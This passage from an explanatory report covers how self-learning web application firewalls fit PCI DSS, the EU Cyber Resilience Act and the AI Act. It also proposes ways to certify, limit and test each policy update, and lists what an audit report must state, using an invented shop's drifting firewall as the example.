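The invented shop accepts cards, so it falls under PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard. Version 4.0.1, from 2024, requires public web applications to have an automated tool in front of them that detects and prevents attacks (requirement 6.4.2). Most companies use a WAF for this.

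Requirement 10.7 covers failures of critical security controls, including firewalls and intrusion detection. A company has to detect such a failure promptly, restore the control, find the cause, and record when the failure began and ended. The guidance's example is a firewall that erases its rules or goes offline, but it also mentions controls that don't work as intended. The exception that turned off script checks for the shop's review field seems to fit that second description, although the WAF never stopped running. The shop would need its saved policy versions to record when that failure began.

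The standard also requires penetration tests at least every 12 months and after significant changes (11.4), but a company is unlikely to count each night's learning as a significant change. Requirement 6.5.1 covers all changes to production systems, which seems to include rules that software writes. Each change needs documented approval and a test that it doesn't weaken security. A company could argue that it approved all the rules when it switched learning on, but it would still need to test them.

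#### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. It lists firewalls and intrusion detection and prevention systems as important products of class II. Manufacturers generally need an outside assessment before selling these products, but makers of open-source products can do the assessment themselves if they publish the technical documentation. A web application firewall offered only as a cloud service will often fall outside the Act.

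Under the dates in the Act, manufacturers have been required since 11 September 2026 to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. The first warning is due within 24 hours. It is unclear whether a gap that a single customer's firewall has learned would count as a vulnerability in the product. The Act's main requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

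Those requirements mostly concern the product's own security, such as known weaknesses, default settings and updates. They don't set a minimum share of attacks that a firewall must block. A product could therefore comply with the Act and still learn to let stored scripts through.

#### The EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, also from 2024, addresses systems that keep learning after they go on sale. Their providers must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs and, where appropriate, take measures against poisoned training data, two problems that a learning firewall can have.

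However, Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, and an ordinary firewall is probably not one. The nearest category covers safety components used in running critical infrastructure, including digital infrastructure. Under Recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify. Recitals are not binding, but they guide how courts read a law, and this one is clear. A product that also controls physical equipment, for example by shutting down pumps when it detects an intruder, could be high-risk.

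### When the certified policy is no longer running

A test result applies only to the policy version tested, but buyers tend to treat it as applying to the product in general. If the shop's WAF relearns every night, a yearly test examines one version in 365. Certification schemes for conventional products can deal with this by naming the exact version. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, certifies a particular version in a particular configuration, and the vendor can ask for an assessment of later changes.

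Laboratory certification works when a vendor releases the same version to all its customers. A firewall that learns from local traffic produces a different policy for each customer, so no laboratory could test every version. The certifier has to examine something that changes less often, or the customer has to repeat part of the test at each update.

#### Approving the way updates happen

A certifier can examine how the software selects training data, labels it, tests a new version and rolls back a bad one. The Cyber Resilience Act permits something close to this, because manufacturers of class II products can have an outside body approve and monitor their quality system rather than examine the product type. The AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that keep learning, by not requiring a new assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented at the first one.

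US medical regulation is more detailed. The Food and Drug Administration can approve a change control plan along with a medical device that uses AI. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what risks they bring. After approval, it can make those changes without a new application.

This approach can fail because a sound process can still produce a bad policy. The shop's WAF added its exception the way its designers intended, from traffic that met its learning conditions. If this happened under a certified process, every step in the record would look correct. A certifier should therefore approve a process only if it includes tests of the policies it produces.

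#### Limiting what an update can change

An operator can let the software tighten rules by itself but require approval before it loosens one, adds an exception or raises a blocking threshold. The operator can also forbid some changes, such as any exception on the checkout page. A solver can check whether explicit rules stay within these limits.

Limits on the size of a change need a fixed reference point. Suppose each update can reduce the share of attacks blocked by at most one percentage point. A policy that loses half a point every night stays within this limit but loses 15 points in 30 nights. A good reference point is the last version that passed a full audit.

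This approach suits a neural network less well, because a small change to its weights can reverse many decisions while a large one may reverse none. The operator has to limit changes in the network's decisions on test scenarios instead.

#### Testing each update before it takes effect

A test gate holds a new policy version until it has passed a set of scenarios. This would have stopped the shop's exception, which would have let through 12 scripts that the old version blocked. Testing can be fast enough even for a firewall that updates every five minutes, since that leaves time for more than two thousand simple requests between updates at the rate of the Go-FTW run.

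Holding back each update until it passes the audit can delay protection against a new attack. To reduce the delay, an operator can apply a new blocking rule after checking only that it doesn't block legitimate traffic, and run the full set of test attacks only on changes that might let more attacks through. With a cloud WAF, the customer often can't hold back the vendor's model, so it can only test soon after each update and switch to its own stricter rules if the result is bad.

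Passing the gate is also limited evidence, because a small set of scenarios will often miss a narrow gap. Periodic full audits that use held-out scenarios need to supplement the gate.

A certificate for a learning firewall could name the approved update process, the permitted changes and the gate. It would lapse if an update bypassed the gate or the next full audit was late. The certifier would also need to see the gate's results, including the failures.

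None of the published results described here follows one self-adapting firewall through successive policy versions in a working network. The NSS Labs retests come closest, covering two versions of each of two products, but the vendors' engineers made those changes. Picus reports every year, but its averages combine many organisations and kinds of defence. These results therefore can't show how often a firewall in use learns to let attacks through, or how long such gaps last.

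### What an audit report has to state

An outsider who wasn't present at the audit needs enough information to check the result and to know when it stopped applying. The report should state:

- the product, software build, signature and model versions, settings and file hashes, and whether learning was on
- the dates of the test, and whether the auditor used a copy, a shadow or the live system
- the requirement sheet, the date on which the shop fixed it, and how the auditor established the correct decision for each family
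- the generators and the number of separate templates, and which scenarios the vendor or the learning software might have seen
- how many attacks the auditor generated, how many were valid, how many reached the firewall, and how many remained unscored or skipped
- the misses and false blocks in each family as counts, with confidence limits
- which gaps are old, which ones an update opened, and what the shop has repaired and retested
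- every policy update since the test and the result of its gate
- who paid for the audit, who chose the product and the scenarios, and whether the vendor could change anything during the test
- the parts of the application and the kinds of attack that the audit left out

Counts matter because they let readers catch mistakes. *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection* (NSS Labs, 2026) reports that a cloud security service blocked 311 of 317 exploits, or 99.05%. But 311 of 317 is 98.1%, and 99.05% would be 314. For the 2025 firewall comparison, the announcement by NSS Labs (2025) gives 6,481 legitimate samples, while the full report gives 6,603. Neither discrepancy changes the conclusions much. The Zscaler announcement also gives the exact product version and explains that the vendor didn't receive the attacks in advance, and an audit report should include both kinds of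 detail.

The auditor should keep working attacks and details of unfixed gaps out of any public version of the audit report, since attackers can read it too. The shop and the vendor need this information to fix the gaps, and an independent reviewer may need to see it in confidence.

The shop's report could state its main finding this way: "The policy version saved on the thirtieth night missed 36 of 400 valid attacks and blocked 4 of 400 legitimate requests. It missed 14 of 40 stored scripts (35%), above the 5% limit. The version from 30 nights earlier had blocked 12 of those 14. One exception on the product-review field let those 12 through. The shop has since removed that exception, so these figures no longer describe the live policy."
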